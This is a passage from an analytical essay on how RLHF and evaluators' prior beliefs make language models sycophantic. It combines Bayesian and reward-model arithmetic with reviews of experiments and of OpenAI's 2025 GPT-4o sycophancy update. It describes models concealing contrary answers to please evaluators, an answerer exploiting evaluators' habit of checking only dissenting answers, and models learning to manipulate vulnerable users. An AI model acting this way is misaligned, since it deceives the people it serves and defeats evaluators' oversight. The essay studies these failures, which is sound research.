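The clearest historical case in the paper comes from a 1938 account, quoted by Gentzkow and Shapiro, of newspaper editors in the American South who all personally opposed mob violence. Almost all their editorials still condoned lynching, because their papers depended on the goodwill of readers who condoned it. The editors clearly knew what their readers believed and wrote to match. But the readers may have punished dissent out of hostility, rather than because they thought a dissenting paper was badly informed, so the case is a better illustration of pandering than it is evidence for this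 explanation of it.

### An evaluator who expects pandering

In the newspaper model's equilibrium, agreeing with the reader no longer improves a source's reputation. The reader knows that ordinary sources pander and gives agreement less weight, so those sources pander just until it brings no further advantage. This creates a tension in the argument, because an answerer panders to exploit a score gap (the fifth premise), but pandering can shrink that gap.

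The reason to reward agreement shrinks more slowly if the evaluator scores the answer and not its source. Suppose the evaluator's belief is right 65 per cent of the time (p = 0.65) and the source's signals are right 70 per cent of the time (q = 0.7). An ordinary source that suppresses 20 per cent of its contrary signals is then right in 76 per cent of its agreeing answers and 56 per cent of its dissenting ones, so an evaluator who wanted to reward correct answers would still favour agreement.

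We can extend the formulas for an honest answerer to calculate how much pandering would reverse the evaluator's preference, though this calculation doesn't come from the published models. Suppose that when the answerer's best answer contradicts the evaluator, with probability s it conceals that answer and agrees with her. When its best answer agrees with her, it gives that answer. The evaluator knows both q and s.

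If her belief is true, the answerer agrees with probability q + (1 − q)s. If her belief is false, it agrees with probability (1 − q) + qs. Her odds after an agreeing answer are therefore her prior odds multiplied by

(q + (1 − q)s) / ((1 − q) + qs).

With q at 0.9 and s at 0.8, this is 0.98 divided by 0.82, or about 1.2. An honest answerer's agreement would multiply her odds by 9. More pandering makes dissent rarer, but dissent still multiplies the odds of the contrary claim by 9, because the answerer contradicts her only when not pandering.

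With q at 0.9, her scores are as follows:

| Share of contrary answers concealed (s) | Agreeing, p = 0.6 | Dissenting, p = 0.6 | Agreeing, p = 0.8 | Dissenting, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Close to 1 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.69 |

As s approaches 1, agreement tells her nothing, and the score of an agreeing answer falls to p. A dissenting answer then deserves the higher score if

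q/(1 − q) > (p/(1 − p))².

When q is 0.9, the left side is 9. If p is 0.6, the right side is 2.25, so dissent wins. If p is 0.8, the right side is 16, so agreement still wins. The two sides are equal at p = 0.75.

An evaluator who is only 60 per cent confident can therefore limit pandering just by expecting it. Once the answerer conceals more than one in seven of its contrary answers, she scores dissent higher than agreement, so it does better to disagree. At 80 per cent confidence, expecting pandering doesn't limit it. Even if the answerer conceals every contrary answer and she knows it, reporting one would lower its score from 0.80 to 0.69. For the same p and q, the newspaper model gives a suppressed share of only 23 per cent, because the source in that model gains by looking well informed and not by having each answer believed.

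So the fifth premise requires the evaluator to be confident enough, compared with the answerer's accuracy, for one credible contradiction to leave her doubtful, but it doesn't require her to be gullible.

The ulcer rater, by contrast, saw two answers side by side. Suppose both came from one model that has a single best answer but sometimes replaces it with one that agrees with her. If one answer agrees with her and the other doesn't, the dissenting one must be the model's best answer. With p at 0.8 and q at 0.9, it has a 69 per cent chance of being right, so she should choose it. If the two answers had come from two equally accurate and honest answerers, she should have chosen the one that agreed with her. In practice, a chatbot's answers also vary at random between attempts, so a dissenting answer may just be a slip, and she can infer less from it.

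All this assumes that the evaluator knows how much the answerer panders. She can't observe that directly, but a long record may give her a clue. With p at 0.8 and q at 0.9, an honest answerer agrees with her on ten questions in a row about 5 per cent of the time. An answerer that conceals 80 per cent of its contrary answers agrees on all ten about 59 per cent of the time. An evaluator who took honesty for granted would be very confident after ten agreements that the answerer was good. If she considers pandering possible, the same ten agreements should make her suspicious, although they could also occur because she is right more often than she thought.

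If the evaluator doesn't adjust her scores, the original incentive doesn't weaken. She keeps giving agreement 0.97 and dissent 0.69 however much the answerer panders. The same is true of a reward model that developers leave unchanged while they train a language model against it.

### Experts who gain by dissenting

Some answerers gain by contradicting the evaluator. Kim and Ryu point out in *Yes-Men and No-Men* that a person who receives an instruction should take account of the information in it, even if his own evidence points the other way. But if only he knows how good his evidence is, he may disobey to look capable.

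Suppose everyone knows that common opinion is right 80 per cent of the time. A poorly informed expert, whose own evidence is right 60 per cent of the time, does best to follow common opinion on every question. An expert whose evidence is right 95 per cent of the time should follow that evidence instead, and will contradict common opinion on 23 per cent of questions. If both are honest, only the better expert dissents, so dissent proves ability. The newspaper model gives the opposite result because its honest ordinary source reports its own information without adjusting for what the reader believes, so the source's mistakes show up as dissent.

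When dissent makes experts look clever, they can dissent just to impress the evaluator. Levy's *Anti-herding and strategic consultation* (2004) finds that decision makers who care about their reputations contradict public information too often, including prior opinion and other people's recommendations. Some refuse to consult advisers even though the advice is free. An adviser who cares only about the outcome may also slant his recommendation because he expects the decision maker to overreact against it.

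The scarcity of smart experts can have the same effect. In *Herding and anti-herding*, Effinger and Polborn (2001) consider two experts who report in turn, each of whom is most valuable if he is the only smart one. If that advantage is large enough, the second expert always opposes the first. Otherwise, he may copy the first.

In these models, the fifth premise holds only for answerers who gain by being believed, or by looking reliable to someone who treats dissent as a likely mistake. A columnist who needs to stand out may have an incentive to disagree. An evaluator gains nothing if her answerer switches from always agreeing to always disagreeing, since she could predict the answer without asking in both cases. A bonus for dissent would therefore make answerers honest only if she could set it so that they gain nothing by distorting their answers in either direction.

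### A user who expects honesty

The alert evaluator takes into account that the answerer may be pandering. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, study the opposite case, in which a chatbot user mistakes pandering for independent evidence.

In the model, a user sees some data, forms a hypothesis and tells it to a chatbot, which replies with a new example. An unbiased chatbot would draw the example from the real world, whatever the user had said. After enough examples, she would settle on the truth, provided it was among the hypotheses she was considering. A sycophantic chatbot instead chooses an example that fits her hypothesis. She then updates her beliefs as probability theory requires, except that she doesn't realise her hypothesis influenced what she was shown.

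As the examples accumulate, she becomes more confident in the hypothesis she started with. Batista and Griffiths also prove that if users choose hypotheses in proportion to how probable they find them, the probability users assign to each hypothesis, averaged over many such users, doesn't change. Users become more certain whether they started out right or wrong, but as a group they get no closer to the truth.

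The earlier formulas show how large the error can be. Suppose a user is 80 per cent confident in a belief and receives three agreeing answers, which she takes to be honest, independent and 90 per cent accurate. If she is right about the answers, her confidence should rise to 99.97 per cent. But if the answerer always agrees with whatever she believes, her confidence should stay at 80 per cent.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people recruited online, using a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants started with the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers were even, though many people suppose that each number must be two more than the last. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, proposed a rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their rule was to be correct. After the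 first round, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supplied the sequences.

The researchers varied the chatbot's instructions by group. For someone who proposed "increases by two", the confirming version might offer 8-10-12 and the disconfirming version 2-8-14. A third version ignored the participant's hypothesis and used a fixed list of random even numbers. The default version had no instructions about which sequences to choose.

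| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To disconfirm the hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In a fifth group, the chatbot praised participants' thinking but had no instructions about sequences, and 11.8 per cent found the rule.

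The confirming chatbot misled people with sequences that fitted the rule, so a participant who checked any one of them would have found nothing wrong. She lacked an example that fitted the true rule but not the one she had guessed. Participants given random sequences soon saw such an example, and although 70 per cent of them still failed to find the rule, they became much less sure of their wrong answers.

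The results are stronger for confidence than for discovery. Participants with the confirming chatbot became more confident and those with the disconfirming chatbot became much less confident, a large difference that held even among people who never found the rule. But the difference between the two chatbot groups' discovery rates, 8.4 and 14.1 per cent respectively, could easily be chance. Participants with the default chatbot found the rule clearly less often than those given random sequences, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

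Batista and Griffiths also describe the default and confirming chatbots as statistically equivalent in their effect on discovery. But their test treated any difference of up to 11.9 percentage points as equivalent, which is more than either group's discovery rate, so it could not have detected a modest difference. Dropout was also uneven, with about 16 per cent of the random group giving no final confidence rating, compared with 2 per cent of the confirming group. These are too few people to explain a gap of more than 60 points in the change in confidence.

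The task was abstract and had low stakes, so people may respond differently when a chatbot endorses their politics or their medical theories. The experiment also doesn't show why the default chatbot behaved as it did. Batista and Griffiths suggest that training on human ratings may have led it to agree, but it may also have treated a request for help with a hypothesis as a request to confirm it, or produced the reply most consistent with the conversation so far.

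## How an evaluator's beliefs become a language model's behaviour

With a little arithmetic, we can follow the ulcer rater's belief through RLHF, first into the reward model and then into the language model.

### One belief, from label to behaviour

If the two opposite answers the rater sees about ulcers come from the same model, and each is independently right with the same probability, they still cancel out and leave her 0.8 credence that stress causes ulcers unchanged.

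Her choice then goes into the data for the reward model. Developers commonly fit this data with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that people's preference between two answers depends only on the difference between the answers' rewards:

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B)).

The difference in reward therefore equals the natural logarithm of the odds that raters choose A. If raters have a credence of 0.8 in the stress answer and choose it in proportion to that credence, they pick it in 80 of 100 comparisons. The odds are 4 to 1, so the reward for the stress answer is higher by ln 4, or about 1.39.

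However, a rater who wants to reward correct answers would not choose in proportion to her credence. If her credence is well calibrated, she will be right 80 per cent of the time by always picking the likelier answer, but only 68 per cent of the time by picking it in four comparisons out of five. If all the raters share her credence and always pick stress, 100 per cent of the labels will favour stress. No finite reward gap fits those labels exactly, so the gap keeps growing until some other feature of the training limits it. If the raters disagree, the labels show how many of them lean each way but not how strongly. Eighty raters who think stress slightly more likely than not and twenty who think it slightly less likely than not would also produce a reward gap of 1.39.

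For the last step, training the language model, Shapira and colleagues use the standard formula for the best possible result:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is the optimisation strength, which is higher when the penalty for drifting from the base model (the model before this training) is weaker. If all agreeing answers earn one reward and all dissenting answers earn another, we can divide the formula for agreement by the formula for dissent:

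new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(β × reward gap).

A gap of log 4 multiplies the odds of agreement by 4 to the power of β. A base model that agrees with the raters 30 per cent of the time has odds of 3 to 7. At β = 1 the odds become 12 to 7, or 63 per cent agreement, and at β = 2 they become 48 to 7, or 87 per cent.

At strength 1, this is the same calculation as Bayes' rule with the raters' 4-to-1 odds as a new piece of evidence. Strength 2 counts that evidence twice. Moving some way towards the raters can therefore be reasonable, and it usually helps. Suppose the raters are 80 per cent confident on each of a hundred questions and are right on 80 of them, while the base model answers correctly 70 per cent of the time whether the raters are right or wrong. Training then has these effects:

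| Optimisation strength (β) | Accuracy where raters are right | Accuracy where raters are wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 90% | 37% | 80% |
| 2 | 97% | 13% | 80% |

A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would see a gain of ten points. Doubling the strength from 1 to 2 adds almost nothing to that gain but removes most of the model's remaining ability to correct the raters.

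### When training amplifies agreement

Real answers differ in more than which side they take, so two answers that take the same side may earn very different rewards. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the base model's answers that show it have a higher average value of e^(β × reward) than those that don't. This is equivalent to a positive covariance between the behaviour and e^(β × reward) among the base model's answers.

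How much the behaviour changes also depends on how varied the base model's answers are. If the model agrees with a false belief only 1 per cent of the time, a reward gap of log 4 raises this to 4 per cent at strength 1. A model that gives almost the same answer every time is therefore hard to shift, though the rate of agreement reaches 14 per cent at strength 2.

Because the reward is in an exponent, a few exceptional answers can outweigh the average when optimisation is strong. Suppose every agreeing answer earns a reward of 1, while nine in ten corrections earn 0 and the tenth earns 5, perhaps because it explains the mistake unusually well. The average correction earns 0.5, so optimisation at strength 0.2 makes agreement more common. At strength 1, the few corrections that earn 5 outweigh the rest, and agreement becomes rarer. The difference in average reward reliably predicts the direction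 of change only when optimisation is weak.

Shapira and colleagues define a mixed-pair bias statistic to trace this gap back to people's choices. A mixed pair consists of one answer that agrees with the user's false belief and one that corrects it. The statistic is the log-odds that people prefer the agreeing answer, averaged over mixed pairs. If people's preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, it equals the average reward gap. Otherwise, it guarantees a gap in favour of agreement only if it is large enough to outweigh the fitting error.

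The statistic can be negative even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat corrections 60 per cent of the time, but the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1 per cent of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54 per cent of comparisons overall, but their average reward is slightly lower than that of corrections, because a very low win rate has a large effect on the log-odds.

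These theorems assume the evaluators' bias without explaining it. They show what training does with people's preferences, whether those preferences come from honest beliefs, politeness or carelessness. Evaluators' inability to check answers is one possible source of the bias.

Shapira and colleagues also measured how often real reward models favour a false view. They used factual questions in which the user either suggested a wrong answer ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure") or challenged the model's first reply ("Are you sure?"). For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate, then scored them all with public reward models trained on human comparisons. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, the answers meant to support the user scored higher on average. The rate was slightly higher for the challenges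 and similar across reward models of very different sizes.

So these reward models favoured correction on most of the prompts. Some of the 30 to 40 per cent may also reflect preferences for style, because an instruction to support the user can produce a warmer or more confident answer, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. At least one prompt has little to do with truth, since the user asks what the model's favourite colour is and suggests blue.

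The second experiment used best-of-N selection, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Larger values of N made the selected answer agree with the user more often on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement, and less often on the others. This is largely expected, because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the answers. But the answers came from a different language model that had not been told to agree or correct, so the experiment does show that the measured gap carries over to answers written without such instructions. A version of that model trained with RLHF also agreed with users' errors more often than the version it started from.

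Best-of-N selection depends only on how the rewards rank the answers, so even a tiny difference in reward can have a large effect. If a model agrees 30 per cent of the time and every agreeing answer scores slightly higher than every correction, the highest-scoring of four answers will agree 76 per cent of the time.

### A learner with a faulty picture of its feedback

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) also assumes that feedback may favour agreement, but it models a learner that misunderstands the feedback as well. The learner repeatedly chooses whether to agree with a user's mistake or correct it, and sees only whether its choice won approval. It wrongly assumes that the two approval rates add up to 100 per cent, so if agreement wins approval 60 per cent of the time, it concludes that correction would win only 40 per cent.

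Suppose evaluators approve 60 per cent of agreements and 90 per cent of corrections. A learner that always agrees will get 60 per cent approval, infer that correction would do worse, and keep agreeing. A learner will switch to honesty only if it already corrects people more than a fifth of the time, which gives it enough evidence that correction succeeds. Xu and colleagues prove that honesty is the only stable outcome when evaluators approve more than half of corrections and less than half of agreements. Without the learner's mistaken assumption, corrections would only need to be approved more often than agreements. When both rates are below half, the mistaken learner keeps switching, because whichever option it has just tried looks worse.

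The mistake can also keep a learner honest. If we treat the earlier scores of 0.97 for agreement and 0.69 for dissent as approval rates, a learner that understood them would always agree. The mistaken learner could settle on either, because both rates are above half. It would settle on honest dissent if it started out agreeing less than 29 per cent of the time.

To test the theory, Xu and colleagues gave models from six families, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a running record of their recent choices and rewards. They varied the two approval rates over a grid and let each model choose 50 times in a row. The models were most reliably honest where the theory predicted it, and switched most often when both rates were low. But a much simpler rule, repeating a choice that was just rewarded and changing one that wasn't, would produce a similar pattern. The researchers also never updated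 the models' weights, so the experiment shows how models respond to rewards described in a conversation, not how training changes them. In the amplification theorems, training compares the rewards of different answers directly, and the model doesn't need a theory about approval.

### Whose belief the reward favours

The argument so far predicts that a model will agree with the evaluator, but sycophancy is agreement with the user, and the two can conflict. If all the raters believe that stress causes ulcers, their choices will reward a model for blaming stress even when the user says, correctly, that the cause is a bacterium. A model trained on those choices would repeat popular errors and contradict users who know better. A sycophantic model would instead blame whichever cause the user believed in.

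Shapira and colleagues mean the second pattern. Their bias statistic measures a preference for whatever view the prompt expresses, which can mean agreeing with users on both sides of the same debate. To explain sycophancy, the argument therefore needs some reason why the evaluator's belief would tend to match the user's.

An evaluator's beliefs shape a language model's behaviour most simply when the evaluator is also the user. When users rate the replies to their own questions, each prompt contains a clue to the rating, because people who write that stress causes ulcers will mostly prefer answers that blame stress. A reward model trained on thousands of such ratings can predict them by checking whether the answer matches the view in the prompt, and it can apply the same rule to topics it has never seen rated. If the ratings come from strangers whose beliefs are unrelated to the prompt, this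 clue is missing, so the reward model can learn which opinions are popular among raters but not that agreeing with the user earns higher ratings.

A failure at OpenAI fits this explanation. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

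OpenAI trained the new version partly to please users, then relied on users' approval when deciding whether to release it. Before launch, the company let a small number of users try the model, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

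The episode is weaker evidence that users rewarded answers because they thought them correct. OpenAI calls its explanation of the cause an early assessment, and it changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations. The updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. A user may enjoy that kind of support without treating it as evidence.

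Experiments also suggest that users prefer sycophantic responses. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that participants in both of its experiments rated sycophantic responses about 9 per cent higher in quality. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6 per cent, compared with a third if the choices had been evenly split. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Feeling understood seems to have mattered more to them than getting useful advice.

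Users are often poor judges of correctness, even when they have a practical task to complete. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), people solving crosswords found one language model more helpful than the others, but it clearly improved their accuracy on only one of five puzzles and made their answers worse on another. The researchers suggest that confident and fluent misinformation may have seemed helpful.

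A model trained on users' ratings can also learn which users to please. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A problem of this kind can be very hard to find in average ratings. The researchers chose how the simulated users would react, so we can't infer from the experiment how common vulnerable users are.

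### When the rater is a stranger

If someone other than the user rates the answers, the argument can still lead to sycophancy when the rater happens to share the user's misconception. How strong this effect is depends on how common the misconception is. Suppose every rater is 80 per cent confident, either in the user's false belief or in its opposite, and chooses in proportion to that credence. A base model that endorses the belief 30 per cent of the time would change as follows at strength 1:

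| Raters who share the user's misconception | Reward gap in favour of agreement | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.75 | 17% |
| 50% | 0 | 30% |
| 80% | 0.75 | 48% |
| 100% | 1.39 | 63% |

The last row also describes users who rate the replies to their own questions, because the rater then always has the user's misconceptions. Having independent strangers rate the replies instead would therefore help a lot with unusual errors, much less with common ones, and not at all with an error that everybody makes.

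A rater who doesn't know the user might also lean towards a view because the user holds it. Suppose she knows nothing about a question but thinks that people who volunteer a hesitant answer are right 60 per cent of the time. The user's remark should raise her confidence in that answer from 0.5 to 0.6, which creates a reward gap of 0.41 in its favour. She is relying on testimony, as people ordinarily do, and would favour whichever side of a debate the user took. This may serve her well in everyday conversations but fail in tests of sycophancy, where researchers deliberately have the user suggest false answers.

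The reward-model experiment gives a small hint about which of these explanations is right. Some of its questions came from TruthfulQA, a collection built around popular misconceptions, and others from TriviaQA, which contains ordinary trivia. If raters' own misconceptions were the main cause, we might expect reward models to favour the user's error much more often on TruthfulQA, but the rates were similar across the collections.

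Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophantic models when the people who write the prompts also label the answers than when independent labellers do. They don't test this, and there seems to be no published test. The GPT-4o update is consistent with the conjecture, since it added ratings from the people who wrote the prompts. But OpenAI does not say who or what produced the primary reward signal that had limited sycophancy, so we can't treat the episode as a comparison between users and independent raters.

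A direct test would have prompt writers and strangers label the same answers to the writers' prompts, then train a separate reward model on each group's labels. Even if the writers' labels were more sycophantic, their beliefs might not be the reason, because they are also the people being flattered. To separate the two explanations, the experimenter would need a third group of labellers, strangers who had said beforehand that they shared the writer's belief. Belief would be the likely cause if this group favoured agreement as much as the writers did, and flattery would be if the group behaved like the other strangers.

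### Why collecting new labels may not help

A reward model that developers leave unchanged can't adjust for pandering, because it calculates a score from only the prompt and the answer. In the ulcer example, the reward gap stays at 1.39 as the language model goes from blaming stress 30 per cent of the time to 87 per cent.

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that a reward model learns from the early language model's answers, which mostly deserve low rewards, and can become inaccurate as training produces higher-scoring ones. In iterated RLHF, developers address this by having people label the improved model's answers, then retraining the reward model and then the language model. They may repeat this several times, although it is slow and expensive.

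Repeating RLHF with new labels brings the reward model closer to those labels. In the simulations of *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), exploiting the reward model's errors did less harm with each round, though the improvements were smaller after the third. But the labels came from a "gold-standard" reward model that defined what counted as a good answer. The results therefore show that new labels can correct a reward model that imitates the evaluator poorly, but the simulations did not test what happens when the evaluator is wrong.

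In that case, new rounds can make things worse. Suppose the raters don't know that the model has learned to pander, so they again choose stress with probability 0.8. If each round trains the latest model at strength 1, it multiplies the odds of agreement by 4, and the probability of agreement rises from 30 per cent to 63, then 87, then 96 per cent. The developer could instead restart each round from the original base model, which *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* found to be the most robust approach for other reasons. Agreement would then stay at 63 per cent, because each round would replace the previous one's effect.

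The new data also contain fewer useful comparisons as the model's answers become more uniform. Only mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees and the other corrects, show whether people prefer agreement or correction. When the model agrees 30 per cent of the time, 42 per cent of randomly drawn pairs are mixed, but at 96 per cent agreement under 8 per cent are.

New labels can reverse the incentive if the raters learn how the model behaves. Raters who know that it panders should prefer the dissenting answer in a mixed pair, which had a 69 per cent chance of being right in the earlier example. If they chose it 69 per cent of the time, the reward gap would be 0.80 in favour of dissent. But the raters can't detect pandering from the two answers alone, so someone would have to measure it and tell them. They would also need fresh information after each round, because once the model stops pandering,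 they no longer have reason to give a dissenting answer extra trust. Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward itself with a penalty for agreement, instead of relying on raters to adjust.

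## How people and AI judges score answers they cannot check

The calculations so far assume an evaluator who wants to reward correct answers and reasons well about which ones are probably correct, but real evaluators may do neither. Psychologists have measured how people's beliefs affect their judgement of evidence since the 1970s. More recently, researchers have studied the choices used to train language models and the AI judges that now make many of those choices. Evaluators often favour what they already believe, but it is much harder to find out why. Better information should shrink the score gap if the gap comes from what an evaluator believes, but may make little difference if it comes from her pleasure in hearing that she is right.

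### Rating a study by its result

In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper recruited 48 undergraduates, half of whom supported the death penalty while the rest opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one apparently showing that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One study compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The researchers swapped the results for half the students, so a preference for one method could not explain the outcome. Supporters and opponents each found the results and procedures that confirmed their own view more convincing. Both groups also reported that reading the studies had strengthened their original beliefs, which left them further apart.

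Experts behave in a similar way. In *Publication Prejudices* (1977), the psychologist Michael Mahoney asked 75 journal referees to review manuscripts that described the same procedures but reported different results. The referees were much harder on manuscripts whose results contradicted their theoretical views. *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (Koehler, 1993) reports an experiment with 297 advanced science students and a survey of practising scientists on opposite sides of a controversy. Both groups rated research that agreed with them as higher in quality. The effect was larger among students with stronger prior beliefs, as the formulas for the score gap predict.

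Even a guess can produce this effect. In *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, Masnick and Zimmerman asked 94 people to predict a study's findings and then showed them a report of it. Those who had guessed correctly rated the methodology more highly and found the results more obvious, important and interesting.

These experiments support the third and fourth premises, that an evaluator's judgement depends on her prior beliefs and that answers that fit them therefore score higher. They are weaker evidence for the second premise, that she is trying to reward correctness, because someone who is only estimating whether a study is right has no obvious reason to find a result more interesting because she expected it.

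### Bias or sound inference?

A careful reader should trust a study less if it contradicts what she believes, just as the reader of the cold-fusion story trusts the newspaper less. Suppose she is 80 per cent confident that the death penalty doesn't deter murder, and thinks a study is equally likely to be sound or worthless. Suppose also that a sound study has a 90 per cent chance of reaching the right answer and a worthless one has a 50 per cent chance. She should then give a study that agrees with her a 60 per cent chance of being sound, and one that disagrees with her a 34 per cent chance. Someone equally confident that the death penalty does deter murder should rate the same two studies the other way round, and neither person would be unfair.

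This explains the ratings, but not why the students ended up further apart. If the reader sees one study on each side and had no reason beforehand to trust either more, the two cancel out and she should still be 80 per cent confident. To become more confident, she would have to use her belief twice, first to downgrade the study that contradicts it, and then to count that study's low quality as further support for it. With these numbers, the mistake would raise her confidence from 80 to 87 per cent. Someone who started on the other side and made the same mistake would move just as far the other way.

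Later research casts more doubt on the growing disagreement than on the ratings. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, ran four studies using essays on two controversial issues. Participants' ratings strongly favoured their own side and correlated with how far they said their attitudes had changed. But people may not report such changes accurately, and someone who feels vindicated may say her view has strengthened when it has not changed. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* separates people who started out moderate and became more extreme from people who started out neutral and took a side. It finds that the first kind of change does occur, but infrequently.

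Political scientists have had a similar argument about voters. Gerber and Green (1999), in *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, ask whether people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule or absorb information selectively. They challenge the traditional view that party loyalty filters how voters see the world, and argue that much of the evidence for bias is also compatible with unbiased learning. Bartels (2002), in *Beyond the Running Tally*, defends the traditional view. He points out that people who learn from the same facts should gradually come to agree, but Democrats and Republicans often continue to disagree widely.

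Voters who start with different beliefs should converge as they receive the same evidence. One voter might give a claim a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2. If both receive five independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false, the first voter should end up at 0.99 and the second at 0.89. The gap between them should shrink from 60 percentage points to 10. If they are still 60 points apart, something other than their starting beliefs must be keeping them there. That could be bias, but they may instead trust different sources. An evaluator who discounts a source for contradicting her is following the formulas correctly, and this slows her convergence with people who trust that source.

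The argument about rewarding agreement depends little on who is right about voters. It requires only that evaluators score agreeing answers higher, which both sides can accept, whether or not the evaluators become more extreme afterwards. But part of the argument is that this scoring is rational. The experiments on death-penalty studies can't show whether the students' ratings were rational, because the students would have rated the studies in the same order whether they reasoned perfectly or just defended their side.

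### Looking harder at unwelcome answers

Lord and colleagues suggested that people take evidence at face value when it agrees with their beliefs and examine it critically when it doesn't. Edwards (1996) tested this explanation of the prior belief effect. Such uneven scrutiny can be a sensible way to use limited time, even though it sounds like prejudice.

The honest answerer described earlier gave 74 agreeing answers, 2 of them wrong, and 26 dissenting answers, 8 of them wrong. A dissenting answer was therefore about eleven times as likely to contain a mistake as an agreeing one, so an evaluator with time to check only one answer is more likely to find a mistake by checking a dissenting one.

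But the answerer can exploit this habit. If it conceals 80 per cent of the answers that would contradict her, about 95 of its answers agree with her, and about 16 of those are wrong. Only 5 dissent, and fewer than 2 of those are wrong. Checking only dissenting answers was a sensible use of her effort when the answerer was honest, but if she continues, she will now miss roughly nine in ten of the mistakes.

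### The choices that train language models

Preference datasets record many more human judgements, but include little information about the people who made them. Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, a collection of crowd-workers' choices published by the AI company Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the crowd-workers' choices from these features. It predicted 71.3 per cent of choices correctly on pairs not used to fit it, about the same accuracy as a large reward model trained on the same collection.

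Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters chose, though an authoritative tone was a better predictor in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, so raters were not choosing answers for agreement alone.

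This analysis doesn't distinguish between users who were right and those who were wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues added that distinction in 2026, using an AI grader that matched human labels on about 92 per cent of test cases. When the user made a valid factual claim, raters in hh-rlhf and on Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by just over 14 percentage points, which is what we would want from raters who know the facts. When the user made an invalid claim about morality or personal relationships, raters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena but by only 3.4 in hh-rlhf. Raters in Community Alignment, a collection of choices by people in five countries, slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to such claims.

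Chatbot Arena's voters judge replies to their own prompts. Someone who describes a quarrel with her sister and asks who was right may vote for the answer that takes her side because she believes it, because she likes hearing it, or both. We can't tell which from the data, since nobody asked the voters how confident they were. The three collections also differ in their users, topics and instructions, so we can't attribute the whole difference between them to who voted.

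Sharma and colleagues' experiment with misconceptions rules out flattery as an explanation, because the crowd-workers were judging replies to someone else. The researchers assembled 266 misconceptions, such as the idea that bulls get angry because a matador's cape is red, and collected five crowd-workers' choices on each. The workers preferred a reply that defended the misconception more often when the misconception was harder. When they did, they may have shared the mistake or been persuaded by the reply. It was designed to persuade, since the researchers told a model to deceive people and then selected the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

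The reward model used to train Claude 2, which was trained partly on human choices, had similar weaknesses. It scored the sycophantic reply above a bare contradiction, such as "That seems wrong to me", 95 per cent of the time. Agreement may explain little of that result, because a full paragraph is more useful than a one-line denial. When the correction came with an explanation, the reward model usually scored it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic reply higher 45 per cent of the time.

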